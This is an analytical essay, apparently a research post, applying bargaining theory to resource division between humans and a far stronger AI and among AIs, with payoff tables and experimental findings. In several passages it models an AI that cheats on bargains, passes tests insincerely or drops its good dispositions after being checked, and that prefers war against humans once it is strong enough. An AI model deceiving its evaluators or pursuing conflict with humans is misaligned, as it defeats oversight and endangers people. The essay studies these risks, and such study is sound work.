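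For an agent to gain from a lasting disposition to keep bargains, others need only read its disposition better than chance, but how much better depends on the payoffs. In a single deal with the payoffs from the previous example, the AI gets 40 if humans won't deal with it, 50 if they trust it and it keeps the bargain, and 80 if they trust it and it cheats. If humans trust an AI with the lasting disposition with probability s and an opportunist with probability f, the trustworthy AI gets 40 + 10s on average and the opportunist gets 40 + 40f. The trustworthy AI therefore does better only if s is more than four times f. Gauthier's own condition is stricter, since constrained maximisers can also lose by trusting an opportunist.

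If humans can't tell at all which kind of AI they face, they trust both kinds equally often, so s equals f. The opportunist then does better unless humans trust neither. Gauthier's argument therefore gives such an AI no reason to stop being an opportunist. The AI can't solve this by explaining itself, because an opportunist could give the same explanation.

Humans might learn to judge AI systems better than they judge each other, for example by running copies of a system through thousands of staged bargains. If the system couldn't tell these from real ones, humans would be less likely to trust a system that keeps a convention only while it benefits. They would also need to know that a system's willingness to keep the convention will last, because an AI able to modify itself might adopt that willingness while humans were checking and remove it afterwards.

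### Sincere compliance under pressure

People who seem to value fairness don't always act on it. Bolton and colleagues describe an experiment by Hoffman and colleagues in which dictators divided $10 and the experimenters couldn't know who had given what. Two-thirds gave nothing, and fewer than 6 per cent gave half. This suggests that dictators in other experiments gave partly to look good to the experimenter, but Bolton and colleagues found no such effect when they tested for it directly, and thought differences in the instructions explained the results better. They also found that dictators decided how much to give out of the money available in the whole session, rather than game by game. If an AI's generosity had a similar limit, it might not extend to every bargain.

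People's idea of fairness can also change with their habits. After the games, Binmore and colleagues asked the students what a fair division would be. Each group's median answer was usually close to what its members were claiming by the end, though individual answers varied much more. About 35 per cent said that people in that situation ought to play fair, and the rest thought it acceptable to use their bargaining power. An AI that sincerely valued fairness might similarly come to see whatever division it was used to as fair. Sincere compliance is still worth having, since some players in the dictator game gave half when a purely selfish player would have given nothing.

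### Telling the two kinds of compliance apart

An equal split is informative only when the AI would gain by breaking the convention, knows this, and believes that humans won't find out or can't respond. Carpenter could compare the students' offers with preferences they had revealed earlier, when they had little reason to hide them. But an AI that knew how humans would use such a test might give cooperative answers whatever its preferences.

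Changing one condition at a time would be more informative. For example, researchers could let the AI discover that there are 200 units to divide when the humans believe there are 100, and see whether it tells them. They could also reduce the chance of future dealings. With the payoffs above, and humans who notice every breach, an AI that complies only for advantage should start to cheat when that chance falls below 0.75. One that values the convention should keep complying below 0.75, and researchers could measure how strongly it values the convention by increasing the reward for cheating until it cheats. To rule out habit, they would have to make sure that the AI understood what it was giving up.

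If an AI starts cheating just when cheating becomes advantageous, that is good evidence that it had been complying for its own benefit. Continued compliance is weaker evidence of sincerity, because an AI that suspects a test has a reason to pass it. A large, unguarded prize is especially likely to make it suspicious. Observers might therefore learn more from many small opportunities to cheat in ordinary dealings, where the AI has less reason to think anyone is checking.

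## Does an equal split still prevent war when the AI is far stronger?

An AI that doesn't value equality accepts half only while half is worth more to it than fighting. With a chance p of winning a war that destroys a fraction d of the resources, it therefore prefers war to an equal split when

p(1 − d) > 1/2.

If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, the AI turns down half once its chance of winning is above 62.5 per cent. If war would destroy a twentieth, that threshold falls to 52.6 per cent. If war would destroy half or more, the AI never gains by fighting instead of accepting an equal split, even when it is certain to win.

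Whether an equal split prevents war therefore depends on how destructive war would be as well as on the balance of power, and the two are probably linked. Goldstein expects conflict to become less destructive as the gap in power becomes extreme. If so, an AI that grew much stronger would have a better chance of winning (p) and less to lose by fighting, so it would stop accepting half sooner than if only p rose.

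The threshold assumes that the AI is indifferent to risk. Suppose instead that it values resources by their square root, so that half of them are worth about 71 per cent as much to it as all of them. With d = 0.2, it then prefers war to an equal split only if its chance of winning is above 79 per cent. But the original threshold would still apply to an AI that found every extra unit of computing power as useful as the last.

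Peace is still possible above the threshold. With p = 0.95 and d = 0.2, war is worth 0.76 to the AI and 0.04 to the humans, so any deal that gives the AI a share between 0.76 and 0.96 is better for both than war.

| AI's chance of winning (p) | Fraction that war destroys (d) | AI shares that both sides prefer to war | Is half among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 to 0.60 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.56 to 0.76 | No |
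| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 to 0.95 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.76 to 0.96 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.48 to 0.98 | Yes |

With d = 0.2, the range of deals both sides would accept is as wide at p = 0.95 as at p = 0.5. But at p = 0.95 the AI would reject an equal split, the division humans would find most obvious, so the two sides need another focal point.

### Claiming more than half

The AI's reason to claim half weakens well before this threshold. Take the earlier game over 100 units, in which every human accepts a claim of 50 and only some accept a claim of 60. An AI with no fallback should claim 60 only if more than five in six humans would yield. If it can get 30 units by fighting, a failed claim costs it 20 units instead of 50, and it should claim 60 if more than two in three would yield. With a fallback of f units, the proportion that must yield is

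(50 − f)/(60 − f).

| AI's fallback | Chance of winning that gives this fallback when d = 0.2 | Proportion of humans who must yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 83% |
| 30 | 0.38 | 67% |
| 40 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 45 | 0.56 | 33% |
| 50 | 0.63 | 0% |

An equal split can fail to prevent war even when it is inside the bargaining range, where both sides prefer it to fighting. In the earlier example, three in ten humans would settle for 40 units or less. The AI does better to claim 60 units than to split equally once its fallback is above about 46 units, which corresponds to a 57 per cent chance of winning. Seven in ten of its bargains would then end in war.

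### Holding out for half

Humans might still hope to wear the AI down by insisting on half. In Abreu and Gul's model, this can work because an AI that thinks the humans will never give in does better by taking half than by waiting forever. *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties* (Compte and Jehiel, 2002) shows that this changes when the parties have outside options they prefer to what an obstinate opponent's demand leaves them. In equilibrium, each rational party then reveals that it is rational as soon as possible.

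This is because pretending to be obstinate no longer helps. An AI that expects 0.76 from war won't concede to anyone who demands half, however long they hold out. Humans who are only pretending would provoke a war if they kept it up, so they do better to stop. Humans who really won't accept less than half will have to fight.

The AI can still gain by being stubborn. If it insists on 0.9, the humans get 0.1, which is more than the 0.04 they expect from war. Humans can also gain by insisting on a small enough share. If they will never accept less than 0.2, the AI does better by taking 0.8 than by fighting.

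Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, tested this reasoning on students who took turns proposing how to split a sum that shrank by a tenth each round. Each student had a one-in-four chance of facing a computer program that always demanded 70 per cent. When nobody could opt out, 45 per cent of the students' opening demands were for 70 per cent, which is consistent with many students imitating the program. When either side could leave with a third of the sum, slightly more than the 30 per cent the program offered, the figure fell to 13 per cent.

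But the outside option did not make the students better off overall. They opted out more often than the theory predicts, sometimes giving up money to avoid an unequal deal, and this cancelled the benefit of less bluffing. When the students bargained only with each other, the option had no clear effect on how many demanded more than two-thirds. Heggedal and colleagues suggest that, without the program, the students had no shared idea of what a stubborn opponent would demand. Humans and an AI could easily lack such a shared idea too, and for them opting out would mean war.

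### Power and existing shares

Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, asks which divisions are safe when one side is stronger. In the model, two states share a territory and take turns proposing new divisions. Each can accept the other's proposal, reject it and make a counteroffer, or attack. A state is dissatisfied if it would rather fight than keep its current share. Because war leaves the two states with less in total than peace does, at most one of them can be dissatisfied.

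If each state knows what war would cost the other, they never fight, however unequal they are. The satisfied state offers just enough to make the dissatisfied one indifferent between accepting and attacking. With p = 0.95 and d = 0.2, humans would offer 0.76 to an AI that held less than that, and keep 0.24, the most they can get without war. The AI can't get more by making counteroffers, because it would have to live with its old share while bargaining continued, and it prefers war to that.

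The two sides may fight if they are unsure of each other's costs of war. Suppose the humans think the AI might require a share of either 0.76 or 0.9, the latter perhaps because it has little use for most of what war would destroy. If they offer 0.9, they keep 0.1 for certain. If they offer 0.76, they keep 0.24 if the AI accepts and expect 0.04 from war if it doesn't. If acceptance and refusal are equally likely, the lower offer is worth 0.14 on average, so they make it and accept a 50 per cent risk of war. They would make the lower offer whenever the chance that the AI will accept it is above 30 per cent.

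In Powell's model, a dissatisfied state either accepts the offer or attacks, and never makes a counteroffer. *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026) reaches a similar result for a seller who doesn't know what a buyer could get elsewhere. When few bargainers are committed to a fixed price, but those few might insist on many different prices, the buyer either accepts at once or leaves. If an AI behaved like this, humans who offered too little might not get to make another offer.

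Powell finds that the risk of war depends on the gap between each side's existing share and what it could expect to get by force. When the gap is small, neither side would gain enough from fighting to make up for its losses, so there is no risk of war. As the gap grows, the risk generally rises. This contradicts two schools of thought in international relations, one that considers equal power safest and one that considers very unequal power safest. Equal power is safest only if the existing shares are also equal. If they are equal and d = 0.2, neither side prefers war as long as the AI's chance of winning is between 37.5 and 62.5 per cent.

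### What could replace the equal split?

#### Existing holdings

People often settle disputes by leaving everyone with what they already have, which is easy to see and doesn't require anyone to measure power. But humans currently hold nearly everything, so the gap that Powell describes between power and holdings would appear early. If an AI held 5 per cent of the resources and war would destroy a fifth of them, it would prefer war once its chance of winning passed about 6 per cent. With a 95 per cent chance of winning, it would accept existing holdings only if it already held at least 76 per cent.

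If an AI could own property, its holdings could grow with its power. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they can trade with humans. War would then also destroy the gains from trade, which would increase d. But humans would still have to accept owning a shrinking share.

#### Borders

It is easy to tell when a border has been breached. Goldstein, who proposes giving AI systems their own territory, suggests Antarctica. If the AI agreed to stay there and then moved into Chile, both sides would know that it had broken the agreement. A limit of 80 per cent of the world's resources would be harder to enforce, because the two sides could disagree about whether the AI had taken 80 per cent or 82.

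In *The Making of the Territorial Order*, Carter and Goemans (2011) found that new international borders in the twentieth century were less likely to lead to later disputes if they followed earlier administrative lines. This fits Schelling's account of focal points, since both sides already know where an old line runs. Old lines may also last for other reasons, for instance because local government and trade have adapted to them.

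Huth and colleagues' study of territorial settlements suggests that law may serve a similar purpose. But a legal claim can only help the two sides choose among divisions that both prefer to war. If a treaty gave humans half of the resources, an AI that expected fighting to be worth 0.76 of them would still have a reason to break it.

The same limit applies to borders. If Antarctica were worth a hundredth of the disputed resources to the AI, a border that gave the AI Antarctica would satisfy it only if it were very weak. Humans and AIs also have no long-standing borders yet. The nearest equivalents may be the boundaries of data centres, computer networks and company property, which humans drew for other purposes.

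#### Round numbers

With p = 0.95 and d = 0.2, the bargaining range includes shares of 80 and 90 per cent for the AI. Either might stand out once both sides know that half is impossible. But with two candidates, the sides may again make incompatible claims, as in the demand game. If the AI claims 90 per cent and the humans claim 20, the claims total 110 per cent and the two sides fight, even though each chose a sensible round number.

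If war becomes less destructive, the range of acceptable shares narrows and may not include an obvious round number. With d = 0.05, the AI's share must be between 90.25 and 95.25 per cent, which just excludes 90 but still includes 95. A range this narrow also leaves little room for mistakes about p. If the AI's true chance of winning were 99 per cent, it would refuse anything below 94 per cent.

#### Shares that follow power

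A split that gives each side a share equal to its chance of winning always falls inside the bargaining range. Both sides get more than they would expect from war, because they avoid the destruction. At p = 0.95, the AI gets 0.95 and the humans get 0.05, only slightly more than the 0.04 they expect from fighting.

Humans do better under a rule that gives each side what it expects from war and then divides the resources saved by peace equally. The AI's share is then

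p(1 − d) + d/2.

With p = 0.95 and d = 0.2, this rule gives the AI 0.86 and the humans 0.14. It keeps some of the appeal of an equal split because both sides gain the same amount from avoiding war. Two parties who reason from symmetry, as Janssen describes, could arrive at this rule if they saw themselves as dividing only what they save by avoiding war.

But both rules depend on p, and the second also depends on d, so neither gives an obvious answer when the two sides disagree about their strength. Existing holdings and old borders are much easier to see, but they may fall outside the range.

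### How people bargain when one side is stronger

Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, ran an experiment that closely resembles this problem. Pairs of players each demanded a share of 549 points, and if their demands added up to more than that, they fought over the whole prize. Each player then bought effort, and their chance of winning was their share of the total effort. In some pairs, the players were almost equally strong, and a unit of effort cost one player 4 points and the other 5. In other pairs, a unit cost the stronger player 2 points and the weaker one 7.

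In theory, fighting was worth 332 points to the much stronger player and 27 to their opponent. An equal split gave each player about 274 points, which was less than the stronger player could get by fighting, so it was outside the bargaining range. When the two players were nearly equal in strength, an equal split was well within the range.

| | Nearly equal strength | Very unequal strength |
|---|---|---|
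| Players who demanded half | 67% | 13% |
| Pairs who achieved an equal split | 46% | Less than 1% |
| Pairs who fought | 26.9% | 53.2% |

Players therefore mostly abandoned equal splits when the stronger side could do better by fighting, as the threshold predicts. But no other division replaced the equal split, and conflict became about twice as common.

When the very unequal pairs agreed, the stronger player got 312 points on average and the weaker one 178. Stronger players who fought averaged about 319, so the weaker players received the whole gain from peace. This resembles Powell's prediction that the satisfied side gives up only what it must. However, only pairs with fairly modest demands could agree, so these averages leave out the players on both sides who demanded the most.

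Herbst and colleagues also tried to create a new focal point by suggesting that the stronger player get 427 points and the weaker one 122. Each player's share matched their predicted chance of winning, and in this game the division also split the gain from peace equally. Players could still demand whatever they liked, and 51.2 per cent of pairs fought, hardly fewer than without the suggestion. Announcing a reasonable division apparently doesn't make people converge on it. Herbst and colleagues suspect that the players disagreed about their chances in a fight or about which division was appropriate.

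Fighting became less common when both players were offered one division that they could only accept or reject. If either rejected it, they nearly always fought. Under this rule, 35.9 per cent of very unequal pairs fought, close to the 33.6 per cent of nearly equal pairs who fought when offered a division matched to their own strengths. Humans and an AI might therefore do better if a mediator proposed one division than if each side announced a claim, provided they could find a mediator they both trusted to judge their strength.

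The proposal also has to reflect the balance of power. When the experimenters offered pairs with very unequal power a division of 305 to 244, the stronger players rejected it 45 per cent of the time. When they offered nearly equal pairs 427 to 122, the weaker players rejected it 62 per cent of the time. Both results fit Powell's account, in which the danger comes from a mismatch between each side's share and its power.

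Other refusals are harder to explain by calculation. Stronger players in nearly equal pairs refused half of the prize 35 per cent of the time, although fighting was worth only 169 points to them in theory. The much weaker players refused 122 points about a third of the time, though this fell to about a fifth in later rounds. Herbst and colleagues suggest that people care about doing better than their opponent, which a weaker player can do only by fighting and winning. An AI that wanted only resources would not have this motive, but humans might, and they could reject a small share that was still much better than war.

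The way people bargain may affect how much unequal power matters. Herbst and colleagues describe an experiment by Sieberg and colleagues (2013) in which players took turns proposing how to split a shrinking sum. If they couldn't agree, a lottery with known odds decided the outcome. Making the odds more unequal had no clear effect on how often the players agreed early. When players take turns, the second can respond to the first player's offer, so they don't have to guess the same division at the same time.

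### An AI that is still growing stronger

Even if humans and an AI could agree on an unequal split today, humans would have to consider what the AI will demand later. Suppose the two sides divide a new unit of resources in each period. The AI's chance of winning a war is 0.5 now, rises to 0.95 after one period and then stays there. A war permanently settles who gets the resources, but it destroys a fifth of them in the period when it is fought and in every later one.

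If the humans fight at once, they can expect 0.4 per period. If they wait, the AI could give them everything in the first period, but in each later period it will accept no less than 0.76, so they can expect at most 0.24.

| Later periods | Most the humans can get by waiting | What they expect from fighting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.72 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 3.40 | 4.40 |

The humans therefore fight if four or more periods follow. With four later periods, peace would preserve 5 units in total and war only 4. An equal split in every period would give each side 2.5 units, while each expects only 2 from fighting. But the humans know the AI will abandon the convention after the first period if it follows it only when doing so benefits it, so they reject the deal.

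If humans could be sure that the AI would sincerely comply and leave them at least 0.4 in every later period, they would have no reason to attack, however far ahead they looked. With four later periods, the AI could keep up to 3 units in peace instead of the 2 it expects from war, so even a selfish AI would gain by binding itself to such a promise if it could.

Gradual growth in the AI's power is less dangerous. By the condition in Powell's 2006 article, patient humans are sure to fight when d = 0.2 only if the AI's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 0.25. Nine separate rises of 0.05 would take it from 0.5 to 0.95 without meeting that condition, because the humans would lose little by waiting one more period and the AI could compensate them for that loss. Goldstein likewise cites work by Fearon suggesting that rational parties can often bargain their way through continuous shifts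 in power. Slow growth may therefore prevent a war, but it would not preserve the equal split, because the humans would still end up with between 0.04 and 0.24 per period.

Concessions can also make the AI stronger. In his 1997 conference paper *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon considers disputes over things, such as territory, that add to a state's military strength. Goldstein gives the example of the Golan Heights, where holding the high ground would have given either side a decisive advantage. Computing power might have the same effect for an AI. Suppose the AI's chance of winning a war is 0.7 and humans satisfy it with a share of 0.56, much of it in computing power. If the added computing power raises its chance of winning to 0.8, it will want at least 0.64 next time.

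Goldstein sees the same difficulty in any dispute over whether AI systems may improve themselves. A compromise that allows a little self-improvement also allows a small shift in power. Humans might offer other resources instead, such as land or money, but an AI that could exchange these for computing power would still grow stronger.

### Weak and powerless parties

People sometimes treat someone with no power better than someone with a little. *Strategy and Fairness in Social Decision Making: Sometimes It Pays to Be Powerless* (van Dijk and Vermunt, 2000) compared ultimatum games, in which the recipient can refuse an offer, with dictator games, in which the recipient must accept it. People making offers were more willing to exploit information that the recipient lacked when the recipient could refuse. The recipient's ability to refuse seems to have made them think of the game as a contest.

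Handgraaf and colleagues (2008), in *Less Power or Powerless?*, varied how much power recipients had in an ultimatum game. Offers fell as recipients lost power, but rose again when recipients had none. The researchers found that complete powerlessness made people feel responsible for the recipient. The recipients didn't expect this and preferred having a little power to having none.

These results don't mean humans should give up their remaining power. Responders who couldn't hurt the proposer did badly in Bolton and Zwick's experiment, as recipients usually do in dictator games. When powerless recipients were treated better, it was because proposers felt responsible for them. An AI that didn't care about humans wouldn't feel that responsibility, and once humans were powerless, it would have no strategic reason to offer them anything.

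The philosopher David Hume described this situation in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagines rational creatures who live among humans but are too weak to resist or retaliate. He thinks humans ought to treat such creatures gently, out of humanity, but would owe them no justice and wouldn't have to respect their property. In his view, rules of justice exist because they are useful to the people who keep them, and the strong would gain nothing by keeping them with such creatures.

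Compared with a far stronger AI, humans could be like the creatures in Hume's example. An AI that followed conventions only for advantage would then have no reason to respect human property, and if it also had no concern for humans, it would have no reason to be gentle. But humans could be certain to lose a war and still do some harm, which Hume's creatures can't. If the AI were sure to win a war that would destroy a fifth of the resources, it would end up with 0.8 of the original total, so it would do better to let humans keep any share less than a fifth than to fight.

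## How would AIs divide resources among themselves?

An AI that offers half only because humans insist on it loses that reason when it bargains with another AI, but it may have other reasons to split equally. Two copies of the same system dividing 100 units of computing power are in identical positions, so Janssen's symmetry argument implies that they get 50 each, even if neither cares about fairness. AI systems from different developers have also learned from much the same human writing, in which people often halve things. If each system knows this about the other, each can expect the other to claim 50 and does best by claiming 50 itself. Language models coordinate about as well as people on some questions researchers use to test for focal points.

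These reasons weaken when the AIs need different things or have learned different ideas of a fair division.

### How experience can make a convention stable

AIs could also come to split equally through experience. In 1993 the economist Peyton Young published a model of how this can happen. In the model, members of two large populations meet in pairs and play the Nash demand game. Each player looks at a random sample of the other population's recent demands and usually makes whichever demand would do best against that sample (Young 2015, *The Evolution of Social Norms*). Occasionally a player makes a random demand instead, by mistake or as an experiment.

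Enough random demands can upset any convention, but some are much harder to upset. When random demands are very rare, the populations spend nearly all their time at the convention that is hardest to upset. Game theorists call this convention stochastically stable.

Suppose the convention gives one population 60 of 100 units and the other 40, and a few members of the poorer population start asking for 41. A player used to getting 60 can claim 59 and be sure of getting it, or keep claiming 60 and get nothing from anyone who asks for 41. Claiming 59 is better once more than one in 60 (1.7 per cent) of the sampled demands is for 41. A player used to getting 40 backs down only when more than one in 40 (2.5 per cent) of the sampled demands is for 61. A 60-40 convention therefore drifts towards equality more easily than away from it. At 50-50 the threshold is 2 per cent for both sides, and every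 other division has a lower threshold for one side.

AIs might be cleverer than these players, who don't consider how the other side will respond. *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (Sáez-Martí and Weibull, 1999) adds players who predict the other side's best reply and respond to that. This sometimes gives them an advantage, but the long-run outcome stays the same if everyone is equally well informed about past bargains.

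Differences in information do change the outcome. A player who sees only two past demands may back down after one or two high ones, so a population with poorly informed members tends to get less. Young describes an experiment by Gallo in which six people at a time bargained over 17 units with a computer program. When each person could learn from four others, they demanded about 10 per cent more than when most could learn from only one. AIs that pooled records of all their past bargains would have a similar advantage over AIs that didn't.

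Reaching the most stable convention can take a very long time. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, simulated agents that demand 30, 50 or 70 per cent and remember their recent opponents' demands. Some populations settled on equal splits. Others got stuck in a "fractious" state in which agents demanded only 30 or 70, because claiming half is never the best reply for an agent that has met only those two demands. Their combined demands often exceeded the total or left part of it unclaimed, so each agent averaged only about a quarter of the total.

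A fractious state is still easier to leave than an equal one. An agent that remembers 100 demands, all for half, won't lower its own claim to 30 until demands for 70 have replaced more than 40 of them. But if it remembers 43 demands for 30, 39 for 70 and only 18 for half, claiming half already earns slightly more on average (30.5) than claiming 70 (30.1) or 30 (30).

Even so, one population of 100 agents remained fractious for more than a billion periods. The time a population takes to leave that state grows exponentially with the number of agents and the length of their memories. Axtell and colleagues point out that people never get a million chances to bargain. AIs might, but a large population of AIs with long memories would also need far more chances to leave the fractious state.

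### When an equal split is wasteful

Suppose two AIs, A and B, are dividing 100 units of computing power, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. A values every unit, but B values only the first 40. An equal split gives B 50 units, 10 of which are useless to it but valuable to A.

Bargaining theory has several rules that avoid this waste. The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains,

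g_A × g_B,

where a side's gain is what it gets from the deal minus what it would get without one. Giving A 60 units and B 40 makes the product 2,400. If A gets 61 and B gets 39, the product falls to 2,379. If A gets 59, it falls to 2,360, because B has no use for a 41st unit.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which dates from 1975, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could possibly gain, and makes that fraction as large as it can. If those maximum gains are m_A and m_B, the condition is

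g_A / m_A = g_B / m_B.

A could gain at most 100 units and B at most 40, so A must get 2.5 times as much as B. A therefore gets 71.4 units and B gets 28.6, each about 71 per cent of its maximum.

| Rule | A's units | B's units |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 | 50, of which B uses 40 |
| Nash solution | 60 | 40 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 71.4 | 28.6 |
| Largest total value | Anything from 60 to 100 | The rest |

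If A demands its Kalai–Smorodinsky share of 71.4 and B demands its Nash share of 40, the demands total 111.4 and both get nothing. If each instead follows the rule that favours the other, they claim only 88.6 units and leave 11.4 unused. Both AIs can easily calculate both solutions, but neither can tell from the calculations which one the other will use.

They can't settle the matter by finding an error in one of the rules, either. Suppose a technical limit lets A use only 80 units. The Nash solution remains 60 and 40, on the principle that removing options nobody would have chosen shouldn't change the result. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to 66.7 and 33.3, on the principle that the split should depend on the most each side could get, which is now lower for A. Two reasonable negotiators could disagree about which principle matters more.

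A shared history might settle how two AIs divide resources. In Young's model, an equal split between A and B would quickly collapse, because B loses nothing by accepting 49 units when A asks for 51. A's share would keep rising until it reached 60, where B starts to lose something it values. In general, the model's long-run outcome is the Nash solution if everyone is equally well informed. But two AIs that meet for the first time to make a one-time division have no such history.

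### Learning agents with different norms

Stastny and colleagues call this problem normative disagreement, meaning that the parties differ over which principle should decide among deals that would benefit both. They trained agents in pairs and then matched agents from separate training runs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate, the newly matched agents typically cooperated. In games with several reasonable ways to cooperate, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if both pursued the same idea of a good joint outcome, and much worse if they pursued different ones.

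Agents can also mistake another agent's adherence to a different norm for cheating. In one game, two agents collect coins on a grid. Some coins can only be collected by both agents together, and collecting only these gives the highest total reward but benefits one agent more than the other. An agent that also cares about inequality would sometimes let the worse-off agent take a coin for itself. Some agents classified such moves as defection and punished them, even though the other agent was following an impartial rule.

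As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose an agent that accepts several norms. If the agent sees its partner following a different norm that it also accepts, it may switch norms instead of punishing the partner. In their simple bargaining game, two such agents failed to coordinate only when they had no acceptable norm in common.

But flexible agents are easy to exploit. If A accepts both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution while B accepts only the Nash solution, A gets 60 units instead of 71.4. Each AI therefore has some reason to accept only the rule it prefers, and if both do, they get nothing. *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (Dawid and Dermietzel, 2004) finds that the equal-split norm can also become unstable when some bargainers respond to their opponent's demand instead of committing to their own. If enough AIs will accept 40 units when an opponent insists on 60, insisting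 on 60 yields more on average than claiming half.

### Equal splits as a shortcut

Language models can discuss their needs before dividing resources. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of models share a pool of resources such as wood and stone. Each model had private projects that needed different mixtures of them. Each could send up to five messages before choosing what to buy, without seeing the other's choice. If together they asked for more of a resource than the pool held, both earned nothing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 2,880 rounds, some with copies of themselves and some with each other.

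The two models requested equal amounts of a shared resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and 48.8 per cent of those rounds fell short of the best joint outcome. Yao and colleagues see these equal splits as a shortcut that spares the models from finding out what the other needs. When they showed both models in one pairing all the projects in advance, wasteful equal splits fell from 5.0 to 1.7 per cent of rounds, which suggests that the models split equally partly because they don't know of a better division.

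Equal splits may be less harmful than the figure of 48.8 per cent implies. Averaged over all pairings and levels of conflict, about 48 per cent of rounds fell short of the best joint outcome, so rounds with an equal split were no worse than the rest. Many rounds failed for other reasons. In 15.7 per cent, the models asked for more than the pool held, often after apparently agreeing on a plan that would have fitted. They also rarely took turns getting the larger reward, which would have been a simple way to share unequal outcomes fairly.

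When the models' goals conflicted most, they achieved 63 per cent of the best joint reward when they could exchange messages and 18 per cent when they couldn't. In these conditions, Sonnet and GPT-5 mini did better together (80 per cent) than either did with a copy of itself (64 and 68 per cent). This is some evidence against the worry that separately trained systems will bring incompatible norms to a bargain, at least when they were trained on similar texts and can talk. However, Yao and colleagues didn't test the developers' flagship models.

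### Conventions that form among AIs

AIs may also develop conventions that nobody gave them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 language model agents play a naming game. Two agents at a time each picked one of ten letters, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters, and the instructions didn't mention a wider group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by the 15th round. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

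Some letters won more often than others, and individual preferences didn't fully explain this. When there were only two letters, agents that showed no preference in their first encounter developed one by their third. They reacted differently to the same pattern of successes and failures depending on which letter had succeeded. A developer who tested one agent on its own would have missed this later preference.

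Once a group had settled on a letter, it kept using that letter. Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always chose a different one. When there were enough of these agents, the whole group switched, though displacing a letter that groups tended to favour took a larger minority.

A follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), measured how models respond to each possible memory and used the results to simulate much larger groups. Above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Given the choice between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", although the individual agents started with nearly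 identical preferences. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) finds that the pull of the majority stays the same or strengthens slightly as groups grow from 20 to 500 agents.

So two populations of AIs could start with similar habits and still end up with incompatible conventions. But the agents in the naming game had no conflict of interest, since any letter would do as long as both chose it. When agents divide resources, each side has a reason to resist the other's convention. Even if a group of AIs came to share equally, they might not be following a convention in the sense used here. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) points out that agents that all contribute generously to a common fund may be acting on shared expectations, but they may also be imitating each other or hoping for better treatment later.

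### Conditional commitments

Advanced AIs might not need conventions if they could bind themselves in ways that others can check. In DiGiovanni's model, two AIs each commit to a program before they bargain. Each program sets what its AI demands, and what it does if bargaining fails, based on information about the other program.

One of DiGiovanni's examples is a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually give in. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if the two disagree. Two of these programs should settle on an equal split, because neither would give in to a demand for everything. The program would take all 100 units from an opponent that always gives in, and would fight one that never accepts less than 70.

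Before bargaining, each AI also decides when to commit and how much to find out first. An AI that commits early to a high demand may push the other into accepting less. The other AI can protect itself by refusing to learn about such commitments until it has made its own, since a commitment it doesn't know about can't influence it. But if both AIs commit without learning what the other has demanded, their demands may be incompatible.

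Most of the bargaining theory discussed so far is about finding equilibria, but DiGiovanni doesn't assume that AIs will reach one, because they may be wrong about each other's commitments. In the earlier example, A might commit to 71.4 units because it expects B to be flexible, while B commits to 40 because it expects the same of A. Both choices are reasonable given those expectations, and greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily correct the expectations.

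Conditional commitments could keep some of these bargains from failing. A and B might each commit to a demand but also agree to split the difference if the demands clash. A demands 71.4 of the 100 units and B's demand leaves A 60, so the midpoint gives A 65.7 and B 34.3. But this fallback also makes it safer to demand more. If A demanded 90 instead, the midpoint would give it 75. The AIs would therefore also need some limit on which demands count, and a norm of fair division could provide one.

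Humans might be able to supply that norm. DiGiovanni suggests that developers could put strong norms of impartiality into a model spec, a document that sets out how an AI should behave, and let outsiders audit it. Two AIs with the same norm could then agree on 60 and 40, or on an equal split, before either was tempted to commit to demanding more. But the bargaining model doesn't represent developers' choices, so it doesn't show whether they would adopt such norms. It also leaves out private information and bargains among more than two AIs.

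### Making failed bargains less harmful

Some bargains between AIs will probably fail whatever norms the AIs follow. To reduce the harm when that happens, someone could give an AI a surrogate goal, which is an extra goal meant to make others threaten something harmless instead of something that person cares about.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who wants Bob to leave a market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Suppose Bob has an AI agent make his decisions and trains it to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. Carrying out this threat would cost her the same, and the agent is just as likely to give in, but if it refuses and she burns the money,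 Bob's business is unharmed.

Alice has to believe that the agent really cares equally about both threats. If she doubts it, she will go back to threatening Bob's business. Even if she believes it, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, so Bob might want his agent to be slightly less willing to give in to the harmful one.

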